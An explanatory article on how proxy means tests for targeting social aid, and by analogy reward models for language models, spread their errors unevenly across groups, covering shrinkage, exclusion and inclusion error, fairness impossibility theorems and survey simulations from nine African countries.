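# How errors from optimizing a learned proxy fall on particular groups of people

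## Poverty scores, reward models and the errors they make

A learned proxy is a statistical model that uses information that is easy to collect to predict something hard to observe, and its predictions then determine a decision. Governments in low- and middle-income countries use learned proxies to choose which households receive cash, food or housing subsidies. Companies that build language models use learned proxies called reward models to shape what those models write. Every such proxy makes mistakes, and these can fall unevenly across groups, as when a formula is right about most households in a country but wrong about most of its herders.

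The *target* is what the decision-maker cares about, such as a household's real living standard. The *label* is the recorded measure of the target on which analysts train the model, such as the consumption a household reported in a survey. The *proxy* predicts the label, so errors can arise in how the label measures the target or in how the proxy predicts the label. In the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development* (2017), the economists Caitlin Brown, Martin Ravallion and Dominique van de Walle reported that in 30 African countries, about three-quarters of underweight women and undernourished children live outside the poorest fifth of households. A program that selected the poorest fifth using a perfect prediction of household wealth would still miss most of them.

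### Why governments predict income

The most direct way to find poor people is a means test, which involves asking applicants what they earn and checking their answers. Grosh and Baker, in *Proxy Means Tests for Targeting Social Programs* (1995), explained why this seldom works in poor countries. Applicants have a reason to understate their income, and the payroll, tax and social security records that could be used to check it cover only a small, mostly richer part of the population. Income is also a poor measure of need where families eat what they grow and earn money only in some seasons. Some countries used simple means tests anyway. In Belize, hospital clerks set fees based on the earnings patients reported. They put nearly everyone in a category whose income limit had not been raised since 1967 and was so low that few households with even one working member would have qualified.

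A proxy means test (PMT) predicts a household's living standard from traits that a visitor can see or easily check, rather than from its income.

### Building the score

To build a poverty score, interviewers first ask a few thousand households, chosen to represent the country, about everything they consume, including home-grown food and gifts. In the same interview, they record visible traits such as the roof, the toilet, the cooking fuel, the number of children and the schooling of the head of the household.

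Analysts then fit a regression. In the common version, which Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2016), in *A Poor Means Test?*, tested on nine African countries, the formula is

y = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + e

where y is the logarithm of consumption per person, each x is a trait, each b is that trait's weight, and e is whatever the traits leave unexplained. The method of least squares picks the weights that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Because y is a logarithm, the weights work roughly as percentages: a weight of 0.2 on a metal roof would raise predicted consumption by about 22 percent. An error about a rich household counts exactly as much as an error about a poor one, although only the poor are candidates for aid. Brown and colleagues also tried training on a plain yes-or-no label, poor or not poor, and got substantially more errors.

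The traits have to be cheap to record and hard to fake, which rules out many informative ones. A form can show whether a family owns a refrigerator, but usually not whether the refrigerator is new or thirty years old and barely working. In the nine countries, the traits explained on average 53 percent of the variation in log consumption, from 32 percent in Ethiopia to 64 percent in Burkina Faso. A typical PMT therefore leaves nearly half of the variation between households unexplained.

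Next, officials collect the traits from everyone who might qualify, without the long consumption interview, and the formula turns each form into a score. Collecting the data is the expensive part. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) cites a median cost of $13 per household, adjusted for local prices, and a review in which the median registry covered only 21 percent of a country's households. People missing from the data form a *coverage gap*. They never receive a score, so an audit of the scores leaves them out too.

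The last step is to set a cut-off. A *fixed line* admits every household whose score falls below a set level. Pakistan's Kafaalat cash programme uses a fixed line of 32 on its PMT scale; according to Dawn, 1.6 million households that belong below that line are missing from the national registry. A *fixed quota* admits a set share of people, those with the lowest scores, whatever those scores are. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) treats this step as a separate decision problem, since the same predictions can lead to better or worse use of the money. Under a fixed line, the number of recipients depends on the model. Predictions lie closer to the average than the true values do (*shrinkage*), so a low line can admit far fewer households than are actually poor.

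### From Chile's card to fifty countries

The idea took hold in Chile. Larrañaga (2005), in *Focalización De Programas En Chile*, traces it to the local social assistance committees of 1979, whose initials, CAS, gave the *Ficha CAS* its name. This card, introduced in 1980, sorted households into five levels. A social worker filled it in at the applicant's home. In the scoring Grosh and Baker describe, cooking with gas or electricity earned four points, coal or paraffin two, and wood none. The worker added up the points and could tell the family on the spot whether it qualified. The scoring was so simple that applicants who knew the formula also knew which answers to bribe the social worker to change. The card also overestimated rural poverty. A 1987 version used 50 variables, calculated the score by computer and kept the exact formula secret.

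The designers of both Chilean cards derived the weights from statistical summaries of many indicators of deprivation, partly guided by expert judgement, rather than from a regression of consumption. The regression version came from research on household surveys. Grosh and Baker credit Glewwe and Kanaan with showing in 1989, on data from Côte d'Ivoire, that simple regression predictions could target transfers much better than giving everyone the same amount. Grosh and Baker repeated the exercise on surveys from Jamaica, Bolivia and Peru, and they appear to have coined the term "proxy means test".

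Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues report that PMTs now guide programmes in at least fifty low- and middle-income countries. Their figure comes from a 2018 review of social assistance between 2000 and 2015, so it is a rough indication of scale rather than a current count. The infrastructure has grown. According to the World Bank's *Social Registries as Digital Platforms for Inclusive Service Delivery* (2025), 62 countries had working social registries (household databases shared by many programmes) in 2024, with 1.1 billion people in them. Not every registry uses a PMT, but where one does, a single score can decide a family's access to several benefits at once.

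### Phone records and reward models

Some programmes score poverty from phone data instead of a questionnaire. Mobile operators already keep call detail records, which log calls, texts and payments but not their content. In Togo, the records of mobile-money transfers include the amount and both parties' balances (*Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, 2024). Analysts survey a sample of subscribers about their consumption, then train a model to predict the answers from patterns in their phone records, such as how they call, top up their credit and move about (*Poverty Mapping*, 2026). They then apply the model to every other subscriber. Togo chose recipients this way for Novissi, its emergency cash programme during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Novissi model predicted the logarithm of daily consumption (*Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?*,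 2022), so the label was much the same as in an ordinary PMT and only the inputs had changed. Nobody has to visit a household to score it, but applicants needed a SIM card to register, so the coverage gap shifts to people without one.

Developers of language models have a similar problem. They want answers that are helpful and accurate, but judging that takes careful people, who cannot read millions of answers. So they collect comparisons, in which a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A *reward model* learns from many such choices to give any answer a score, r, so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer a rater will pick. In the standard form, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means an 88 percent chance. Developers usually report the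 model's *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs that it ranks as the rater did.

The score then becomes something to maximize, which OpenAI calls "a proxy objective". The simplest method, *best-of-n*, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Either method can raise the score so far that real quality stops improving or falls, which researchers call *overoptimization*.

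### Counting the errors

A hypothetical district has 1,000 households, 200 of them poor, and enough money for 200 transfers. The government pays the 200 households with the lowest scores. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Selected | Not selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Not poor | 90 | 710 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

*Exclusion error* is the share of households that should be selected but are left out. *Inclusion error* is the share of selected households that should not have been. Older studies call these undercoverage and leakage. Here the rule leaves out 90 of the 200 poor households, and 90 of the 200 households it selects are not poor, so both errors are 45 percent. The denominators are easy to confuse. Of the 800 households that are not poor, 90 receive a transfer, or about 11 percent, and a report that gave this figure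 as the error rate would make the same programme look four times better. Overall accuracy is even more misleading, because the rule classifies 820 of the 1,000 households correctly, but a rule that paid nobody would classify 800 correctly.

All of these are *headline error rates*, computed over the whole population and not group by group.

The two 45s match because there are exactly as many places as poor households, so each poor household that the rule misses leaves a place for one that is not poor. Write P for the number of poor households, S for the number selected and H for the number that are both. Exclusion error is (P − H)/P and inclusion error is (S − H)/S, so the two are equal when S equals P. Brown and colleagues therefore report a single "targeting error rate" for such cases. The equality holds for the district as a whole but need not hold within any group, because a place that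 one group's poor household loses can go to a household from another group.

With a fixed line, the two error rates can differ. Suppose the line admits only 80 households, 50 of them poor. Exclusion error rises to 75 percent, while inclusion error falls to 37.5 percent. The programme now costs less and does better on inclusion error, the measure that finance ministries tend to watch. Brown and colleagues note that governments and international lenders worried about cost have put more weight on inclusion errors, which increase public spending, than on exclusion errors, which reduce it. Moving the line lowers one error rate and raises the other. In Grosh and Baker's Jamaican simulation, raising the cut-off from the 30th to the 40th percentile of consumption, while still counting only the poorest 30 percent as poor, reduced exclusion error from 41 percent to just over 30 and increased inclusion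 error from 34 percent to nearly 40.

The size of a programme limits how low its error rates can go, however good the model is. If the share of people covered (S) is smaller than the share who are poor (P), exclusion error cannot fall below 1 − S/P. A programme for 20 percent of people, in a country where 40 percent are poor, must miss at least half of the poor even with perfect information. If S is larger than P, inclusion error cannot fall below 1 − P/S. Paying all 1,000 households in the district would bring exclusion error to zero and inclusion error to 80 percent. A high exclusion rate may therefore be due mostly to the budget rather than the formula.

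The World Bank's *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* (2022) gives the example of an economy of ten people. Four are poor, with incomes of $6, $8, $11 and $15, and a programme that aims to reach the poorest fifth has room for two. Whether it pays the two poorest or the people on $11 and $15, its exclusion error measured against the poverty line is 50 percent and its inclusion error is zero. Measured against the programme's aim, however, the first choice has no errors, while the second excludes both people it was meant to reach and pays two it was not.

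### Where the comparison holds

A PMT and a reward model share a structure, and the table sets the parts side by side.

| | Proxy means test | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A household's real living standard | What people really prefer in an answer |
| Label | Consumption recorded in a survey | A rater's choice between two answers |
| Learned proxy | A score from housing, family and possessions | A score for an answer to a prompt |
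| Decision | Who receives aid | Which answer a user sees, or which answers the language model learns to give |
| Affected groups | Poor households whose traits make them look better off | People whose preferences the raters or the score misjudge, and people whom the answers describe |

Poverty targeting differs from language model training in that households compete for a fixed budget. Under a quota, an error that gives one family a transfer denies it to another. By contrast, a language model can improve for one group of users without getting worse for another. But if two groups want opposite answers to the same prompt, their interests conflict, because a score that doesn't depend on who is asking can rank the two answers in only one order.

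The other difference is that reinforcement learning changes the answers being scored, whereas a poverty formula scores households that already exist. A family can hide a radio before the social worker calls, but when Grosh and Baker simulated a quarter of households misreporting their size, schooling and small possessions, exclusion error only fell from 41.0 to 40.2 percent. Families do not otherwise change themselves to suit a formula, so an error rate from a good, recent survey describes roughly the population that the programme will assess. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, including the kinds that the reward model overrates, so an accuracy figure from before training describes answers that the finished model may no longer give. Best-of-n is in between. It only selects among answers that the language model could already produce, much as a quota selects among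 households, but with n at 64 it keeps just one candidate in 64.

The headline rate shows that 90 poor households are missed in the district of 1,000, but not which ones or how poor they are. If half of the 200 poor households are herders, the 90 could include 45 herding families or 80. All 90 could live just under the poverty line, or they could be the poorest families in the district. Similarly, knowing that a reward model ranks three pairs in four correctly doesn't reveal which groups its errors affect or how serious those errors are. The question is therefore whether a headline error rate predicts how many people lose, which group they belong to, and how badly they lose.

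## Theory: how equal accuracy can exclude one group more than another

A poverty formula can be right on average for every group and still leave out far more of the poor in one group than in another. This can happen even with accurately reported data and a correctly fitted regression, because least-squares predictions vary less than the outcome they predict. The size of that difference depends on how well the traits on the form predict a household's living standard, and they may predict it much better for some kinds of household than for others.

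### Why the poorest look less poor

Write y for a household's true log consumption, ŷ for the prediction and e for the residual, so that y = ŷ + e. Least squares leaves the residual uncorrelated with every trait in the formula. If the residual still rose with the quality of the roof, a different weight on roofs would make the squared errors smaller. The prediction is a weighted sum of the traits, so the residual is uncorrelated with the prediction as well. Its covariance with true consumption is then

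Cov(y, e) = Cov(ŷ, e) + Cov(e, e) = 0 + Var(e)

This is positive unless the formula is perfect, so residuals tend to be negative for poor households and positive for rich ones. The formula therefore tends to overestimate the poorest and underestimate the richest. Brown and colleagues give the identity in a footnote and draw the same conclusion.

Dividing by Var(y) gives the size of the effect. The residual changes by 1 − R² for each unit of true consumption, where R² is the share of the variation that the traits explain. If consumption and errors follow the normal curve, households with true log consumption y receive an average prediction of

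μ + R²(y − μ)

where μ is the population average. With an R² of 0.5, close to the average in the nine African surveys, the prediction goes only half the distance from the average to the truth.

If log consumption is scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a poverty line at the 20th percentile lies at −0.84. The predictions have a variance of 0.5, so their standard deviation is 0.71. The share of predictions below the line is Φ(−0.84/0.71) = Φ(−1.19), or about 11.7 percent, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. A government that pays every household predicted to be below the line would pay 11.7 percent of households, although 20 percent are poor. It would reach only 39 percent of the poor, and a third of its payments would go to people who are not poor.

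Households at the 5th percentile, at −1.64, get an average prediction of −0.82, which is just above the line, so the programme misses slightly more than half of them. The programme misses more poor households when the traits are weaker predictors. With an R² of 0.1, the formula would classify only 0.4 percent of households as poor. Brown and colleagues note that in theory a proxy means test could classify no one as poor in a country where many people are.

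These predictions are still calibrated. Among households with a predicted value of −1, true consumption averages −1. The bias appears only when someone sorts households by true consumption, which officials running a programme can't do because they have only the predictions.

A fixed quota solves part of the problem. When predictions shrink by the same proportion for everyone, the ranking stays the same, and paying the lowest-ranked 20 percent fills all the places. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, give a formula for the share of the worst-off that such a quota finds:

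V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) / β

Here α is the share of people the programme can select, β is the share in need, and Φ₂ is the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation √R² both fall below the stated values. With α and β both at 20 percent and R² at 0.5, V is 57 percent, so exclusion error is 43 percent. With the same predictions, exclusion error under the fixed line is 61 percent.

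The normal curve is a simplification, but it often roughly fits the logarithm of income, and taking logarithms does not change anyone's rank. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also found that their main conclusions held in records of several hundred thousand German jobseekers, which do not meet the model's assumptions. One of these conclusions is that when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85 and the programme has no more places than there are people in need, a small increase in the share selected finds at least as many additional worst-off people as an equal increase in R². Which is the better use of money depends on what each costs. The normal model would be a poor guide where rare errors are much larger than it predicts, which matters when a developer optimizes hard against a reward model.

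Economists who map poverty have long known that predicted incomes vary less than actual incomes. *Predicting Poverty* (Verme, 2025) describes how they address the lost variance with multiple imputation, a statistical method for filling in missing values, which in effect adds random variation back to the predictions. This can correct an estimate of how many people in a region are poor, but it doesn't help in choosing individual households because it would make their ranking partly random.

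### Two equally poor groups

Now suppose a country has equal numbers of town households and herding households. Consumption has the same distribution in both groups, so 20 percent of each is poor. The form records roofs, toilets and furniture, which predict consumption better for town households than for herders, whose wealth is in animals. These traits explain 60 percent of the variation in consumption among town households and 30 percent among herders. Analysts know each household's group and fit the best formula for each group, so predicted consumption is calibrated in both.

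The herders' predictions vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.55 compared with 0.77 for town households. The same poverty line therefore lies 1.54 standard deviations below the average for herders and 1.09 below it for town households. The programme selects about 6.2 percent of herders and 13.9 percent of town households, though the two groups are equally poor. The table also includes two other rules, and all its figures follow from the normal model.

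| Rule | Town: selected | Herders: selected | Town: exclusion error | Herders: exclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone predicted below the 20th percentile | 13.9% | 6.2% | 51% | 81% |
| The 20% of all households with the lowest predictions | 24% | 16% | 31% | 61% |
| Everyone predicted below the 80th percentile | 86% | 94% | 5% | 3% |

Every place in the quota is filled, but town households get three-fifths of them. Poor herding households are about twice as likely to be excluded as poor town households. The overall exclusion error of 46 percent therefore understates the rate for herders and overstates it for town households.

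The gap is widest among the poorest households. At the 5th percentile of true consumption, the fixed line includes 62 percent of town households and 22 percent of herding households. This is because very poor herders often have forms that look ordinary, while the forms of very poor town households usually reflect their poverty.

In the bottom row the direction reverses. When the line is at the 80th percentile, four-fifths of each group should qualify, and the programme selects about 86 percent of town households and 94 percent of herders. The herders' predictions bunch more closely around the average, which is now on the qualifying side of the line. The direction changes when the line is at the average, where the programme selects half of each group. A benefit meant for most of the population tends to favour the people whom the form describes badly, and one meant for the poorest tenth or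 fifth tends to leave them out. Accuracy in each group is the same in both cases, so an auditor also needs to know where the line is to tell which group loses.

Part of the gap comes from ranking by predicted consumption when the aim is to find poor people. If the formula predicts exactly average consumption for both a town household and a herder household, the town household has a 9 percent chance of actually being poor and the herder household has a 16 percent chance, because the herder's true consumption could be much further from the prediction. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues show that ranking people by their probability of being in need finds the most people in need. This matches a ranking by predicted consumption when errors have the same spread for everyone. With the quota here, ranking by probability would select about 22 percent of town households and 18 percent of herders, which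 narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

Precision also matters for the size of payments. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* considers a government that wants to bring incomes as close as possible to the poverty line and sets transfers as if each prediction were exact. The paper proves that this approach is inadmissible, a term from decision theory meaning that some other affordable rule does at least as well for every possible set of true incomes and better for some. The rule it proposes can pay different amounts to two households with the same predicted income if one prediction is less precise.

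### The same problem in hiring

Economists first studied this effect in job markets. In 1972 Edmund Phelps proposed a model in which employers use a test to judge applicants from two groups. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restated it. An applicant's test score is true skill plus random error. The employer predicts skill as

(1 − γ) × group average + γ × test score

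where γ, the reliability of the test, is the squared correlation between score and skill. It does the work that R² does in the poverty formula. If the test is less reliable for one group, the employer leans more on that group's average and less on the applicant's own score. Plotted against the score, the predictions for two equally skilled groups are straight lines that cross at the average. Above it, the same score earns a worse prediction for the applicant from the less reliably tested group, and below it a better one.

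Phelps had assumed that the test was more reliable for black applicants than for white ones. Aigner and Cain found this unappealing, because research had found that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, a US college admissions test, predicted black students' grades less reliably than white students'. They also argued that a difference in reliability does not amount to discrimination between groups in pay, whichever group the test is more reliable for. If employers hire everyone and pay each worker the predicted value of their work, gains at one end of the scale cancel losses at the other, and equally skilled groups earn the same on average.

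That cancelling stops when employers hire only the applicants with the highest predicted skill. Aigner and Cain drew on work by the psychologist R. L. Thorndike to describe an extreme case, in which a test measures skill perfectly for white applicants and not at all for black applicants. A minimum wage makes only workers of above-average predicted skill worth hiring. Half the white applicants get jobs and no black applicants do, though skill has the same distribution in both groups. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) surveys later work on this theme, including a 1996 result by Cornell and Welch in which members of the dominant group can send employers more signals of their ability. As the number of applicants per job grows, the probability that the dominant group fills every job approaches one.

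Aid programmes select people from the bottom of a scale rather than the top, but the mathematics is the same because the normal curve is symmetrical. Aigner and Cain doubted that such effects explained much of the pay gap, partly because a large gap should create a market for tests better suited to the group that existing tests measure badly. A government with a single household registry probably faces no similar pressure to fix the problem.

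The effect also appears in risk scores. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) reports that groups whose risk is harder to predict tend to receive less extreme risk estimates, and so are likely to be under-represented when an institution selects the people with the highest estimated risk. This harms them if the people selected receive extra medical care, but may not if they receive police attention.

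Noise can also have the opposite effect. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) studies a decision-maker who sees each candidate's true quality plus random noise and ranks candidates by that noisy score. Here noise widens the spread of scores instead of narrowing it. The group with noisier scores gets more than its share of places when fewer than half the candidates can be selected, and less than its share when more than half can.

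Which way the errors fall depends on whether the score has been shrunk toward the mean. Suppose the government dropped the regression and asked each household what it consumed, and the answers contained random errors that gave them a reliability of 0.6 in town and 0.3 among herders. A line at the 20th percentile of true consumption would then admit 26 percent of town households and 32 percent of herders, the reverse of the result for predictions. An auditor therefore needs to know how the analysts built the score, as well as that it is noisier for herders, to tell which group the errors exclude more.

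In the model that Emelianov and colleagues use, forcing equal selection rates for the two groups always raises the average quality of the people selected in a single round, because it removes some who got in by luck. But with least-squares predictions, ranking by predicted consumption already selects the poorest set of recipients, on average, that the data allow, so any rule that evens out selection rates will pay a slightly richer set.

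### What one error rate can hide

If two groups each have 100 poor people, an overall exclusion error of 50 percent can mean 50 missed in each group, or 20 in one and 80 in the other.

The headline rate is a weighted average of the group rates:

E = w·E₁ + (1 − w)·E₂

where w is the first group's share of the poor. This puts very little constraint on a small group. If herders are a tenth of the poor, a headline rate of 50 percent is compatible with missing none of them or all of them. Even a headline rate of 5 percent, far better than proxy means tests achieve, would allow the programme to miss half the herders. A reform can also improve the headline while making things much worse for the minority. If exclusion error falls from 50 to 39 percent for everyone else and rises from 50 to 95 percent for herders, the overall rate still drops to 45 percent.

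A reward model with an overall pairwise accuracy of 75 percent could be right 90 percent of the time for one group of raters and 60 percent of the time for another group of equal size, when random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

Exclusion rates also count every missed household the same, however poor it is. *Predicting social assistance beneficiaries* (Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann, 2024) proposes weighting errors by need, with weights that depend on how much a society dislikes inequality. With a moderate dislike of inequality, missing a household at half the poverty line counts twice as much as missing one at the line. A formula that misses six households at half the line then does more harm than one that misses ten at the line. The choice of weights is a political judgement, and it can change which formula ranks better.

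### Four sources of group differences

So far we have assumed that the data are accurate and the only problem is missing information. Dietrich and colleagues give a broader account that starts with consumption as recorded in a survey when the model was trained. They write Δy for the gap between recorded and true consumption, Δϑ for the change in consumption between training and use, and ε for the error of the estimate. Predictions for two groups can differ for four reasons.

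Analysts usually check the formula with a held-out test. They fit it to some of the surveyed households, then compare its predictions with the recorded consumption of the rest. This test reveals only some of the four sources.

| Source | What differs between the groups | Does a held-out test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates | How much they really consume | Yes, but mixed with label bias |
| Label bias | The average of Δy | No |
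| Instability over time | The average of Δϑ | Only with data from the time of use |
| Estimation error | The average of ε | Yes, if the test reports results by group |

Label bias is the hardest to find because the formula is tested against the same kind of labels it was trained on. Suppose that large families consume as much per person as small ones, but the one member who answers the survey does not know what everybody ate and reports 10 percent too little. The formula then underestimates large families' consumption. Large families in the held-out sample under-reported in the same way, so the predictions match their records and the test does not reveal the error. Small families with the same true consumption now rank as richer and lose places. Researchers would have to measure consumption a second way to tell how much of a recorded gap between groups is a real difference in living standards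 and how much is bias in the answers.

The test also misses instability over time, for a similar reason. If the survey was taken after the harvest, a random sample held out from it only describes conditions at that time, but the programme may choose its recipients in the hungry months. This is easier to remedy because new interviews at the time of use would reveal the change, but they cost money and their results arrive late. Dietrich and colleagues found that label bias worked against smaller households in surveys from Tanzania, and that seasonal instability did the same in surveys from Malawi.

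Their definition of estimation error compares only averages. In the example of the town and the herders, the average error is zero in both groups, so the formula would pass an audit that compared only average errors. Yet under the fixed line it misses 51 percent of the poor in one group and 81 percent in the other. These exclusions come from the spread of the errors. A held-out test can show the difference if it reports R² or exclusion error separately for each group.

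Measuring a group's exclusion error also requires enough poor households from that group in the test data. If a survey covers 3,000 households and analysts hold out a fifth for testing, as Dietrich and colleagues did with their own data, the test set has 600 households. At a poverty rate of 20 percent, 120 of them are poor, and a group that makes up 5 percent of the poor contributes six. One extra miss raises that group's exclusion error by 17 points. If analysts rotate the held-out part so that every household is tested once, the group contributes 30 poor households, but the standard error on an exclusion rate of 50 percent is still about nine points.

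Reward models have the same problem because developers usually test them on comparisons held out from their training collection, which the same pool of raters judged under the same instructions. High accuracy on those pairs shows that the model has learned the raters' choices, but not whether other people would choose the same way.

### When fairness conditions conflict

Even with perfect labels and a large sample, an auditor would still have to decide what to equalize across groups. Two results from 2016 and 2017 show that some reasonable fairness requirements conflict. Both grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The company that made the score replied that a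 high-risk rating was right equally often for both races.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider scores that express a probability, such as the probability that a household is poor. They set three conditions:

1. Calibration within each group: of the people in a group who get a score of 30 percent, 30 percent are poor.
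2. Balance among the poor: poor people have the same average score in both groups.
3. Balance among the non-poor: people who are not poor have the same average score in both groups.

They prove that all three can hold only if the groups have equal poverty rates or the score predicts perfectly. The core of the proof is short. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its poverty rate, b. If x is the average score of the non-poor and y the average score of the poor, then

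(1 − b)x + by = b

Suppose half the people in the north and a fifth of those in the south are poor. The north's equation simplifies to x + y = 1 and the south's to 4x + y = 1. If x and y are the same in both regions, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every non-poor person must score 0 and every poor person 1. The result holds for any way of producing scores, including human judgement. A second theorem shows that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal poverty rates or nearly perfect prediction.

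Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reaches a related result for yes-or-no decisions. In the vocabulary of aid programmes, her equation is

F = [p / (1 − p)] × [I / (1 − I)] × (1 − E)

where F is the share of non-poor people whom the programme selects, p is the poverty rate, I is inclusion error and E is exclusion error. If two groups have different poverty rates, then F, I and E cannot all be the same in both, unless the rule makes no errors of inclusion or finds none of the poor.

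Suppose each region has 100 households, of which 50 are poor in the north and 20 are poor in the south, and the programme has an exclusion error of 40 percent and an inclusion error of 25 percent in both. It pays 30 poor and 10 non-poor households in the north, and 12 poor and 4 non-poor households in the south. The programme therefore pays 20 percent of the north's 50 non-poor households and 5 percent of the south's 80.

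This outcome is tolerable for a cash programme. The rates that matter most to poor people and to the budget are equal, and the inequality is that northern households are more likely to receive money they were not meant to get. In a criminal court, the same inequality means that people who would not have reoffended are more likely to face a harsher penalty because of their group. In the Florida data that Chouldechova studied, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. Suppose a court wanted defendants who would not reoffend to have the same chance of a high-risk rating whatever their race, and wanted that rating to stay equally reliable for both races. It would have to accept a score that missed about 70 percent of the black defendants who did reoffend. Chouldechova suggests that it may be better to let the rating's reliability differ between groups, for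 instance by using different cut-offs.

The theorems do not rule out equal exclusion errors, so a government cannot cite them to excuse a programme that misses 31 percent of the poor in town and 61 percent of poor herders. The poverty rates in that example are equal, which is one of the exceptions Kleinberg and colleagues allow. All three of their conditions could therefore hold. The simplest way is to give everyone the same score, but that score would be useless for choosing recipients. The conditions could also hold if the form included better questions for herders, such as questions about their animals, until it described both groups equally well.

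Without better questions, the programme would have to raise the line for herders to reach the same share of poor herders as it reaches of poor town households under the fixed line. It would then select about 22 percent of herders, compared with 13.9 percent of town households, and about 55 percent of the herders it paid would not be poor, compared with 30 percent of town recipients. Better calibration would not remove this tradeoff, because the predictions are already calibrated in both groups. Multicalibration, which requires calibration across many overlapping groups at once, would not remove it either. The government has to pay for more information about herders, pay more herders who are not poor, or leave out a larger share of poor herders than of poor town households.

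Both theorems also assume that the recorded outcome is the true one. Chouldechova points out that courts want to predict crimes, while the data contain only the crimes for which the police caught someone. According to the FBI, police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015. If the police catch a larger share of offenders from one group than from another, a score that meets a fairness condition on the recorded outcomes can still violate it on the actual ones.

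## Simulations on household surveys: which poor households a proxy means test misses

Researchers can simulate an aid programme using a household survey that records both living conditions and consumption. They fit a formula to the survey, score every household with it, and select households using a fixed cutoff or a fixed quota. They then compare the selection with each household's reported consumption.

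A simulation assumes that interviewers fill in every form correctly, nobody lies, and the money arrives before anyone's circumstances change. Its errors therefore come only from the formula and from mistakes in the consumption data, and a real programme will usually have more. Kidd, Gelders and Bailey-Athias (2017) call the simulated errors "in-built design errors" in *Exclusion by design*.

Simulations can also overstate the formula's accuracy if researchers test it on the same households they fitted it to. Brown and colleagues did this in their main results, where the formula for Ethiopia explained 32 percent of the variation in log consumption. In *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information*, Juan Yamin fitted a similar formula to 500 Ethiopian households and used it to predict consumption for the others. It explained only 12 percent of the variation. Part of the gap is probably due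 to the small sample and to predicting consumption rather than its logarithm.

### Nine African countries

The surveys Brown and colleagues used cover 2,650 to 10,265 households each. The basic form recorded the usual housing traits, the household's size, make-up, religion and region, and the sex, schooling and occupation of its head. In the results below, the poverty line is at the 20th percentile of each country's consumption, so a fifth of people in each country count as poor.

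| Country | R² | People predicted to be poor | Exclusion error, fixed line | Exclusion and inclusion error, 20% quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | 0.64 | 8% | 75% | 52% |
| Ethiopia | 0.32 | 2% | 95% | 62% |
| Ghana | 0.56 | 12% | 63% | 43% |
| Malawi | 0.57 | 4% | 88% | 55% |
| Mali | 0.42 | 0% | 100% | 55% |
| Niger | 0.63 | 5% | 88% | 58% |
| Nigeria | 0.58 | 12% | 55% | 39% |
| Tanzania | 0.59 | 6% | 82% | 51% |
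| Uganda | 0.50 | 10% | 66% | 46% |

On average, the fixed line missed 81 percent of the poor, and 48 percent of the people it selected were not poor. With the quota, both errors averaged 51 percent. The normal model's exclusion errors were lower, at 61 percent with the line and 43 percent with the quota, even though that example used a slightly lower R² than the 0.53 average here.

Most of the exclusion under the fixed line comes from shrinkage. Only 8 percent of people had predicted consumption below the line, so the programme would have missed 60 percent of the poor even if everyone it selected had been poor. In Mali the formula put only one household below the line, and that household was not poor. Across the nine countries, the formula overestimated the consumption of the poorest fifth by about 50 to 100 percent on average. Errors in selecting non-poor households were milder, since many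 of those households were fairly close to the line.

These averages come from the working paper of December 2016. Brown and colleagues published a journal version in 2018, and *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* cites it for an average exclusion error of 72 percent and an inclusion error of 37 percent. The two versions may differ mainly in how they average. The working paper's 48 percent is the simple average of nine national rates, including Mali's 100 percent, which is based on one household. Pooling the people of all nine countries, using the working paper's national rates and rough population figures for 2013, gives an exclusion error of about 73 percent and an inclusion error of about 36 percent.

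In their 2017 magazine article, Brown and colleagues wrote that the test counts 40 percent of non-poor households as poor. That is impossible if it counts only 8 percent of all people as poor, and the working paper's averages imply that it selected about 5 percent of the non-poor. The 40 percent is probably the inclusion error, meaning the share of households counted as poor that are not poor.

### Small programmes and noisy surveys

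The PMT does better than a lottery by the figures of Kidd and colleagues, who favour universal benefits over poverty targeting and consider it reasonable to describe the PMT as a lottery. If a programme paid a tenth of the population, a lottery would miss 90 percent of the poorest tenth, and they estimate that the PMT would miss around 60 percent. If it paid a fifth, a lottery would miss 80 percent of the poorest fifth and the PMT about 50 percent. A household in the poorest fifth would still have only a roughly even chance of selection, so it might see little difference between the two.

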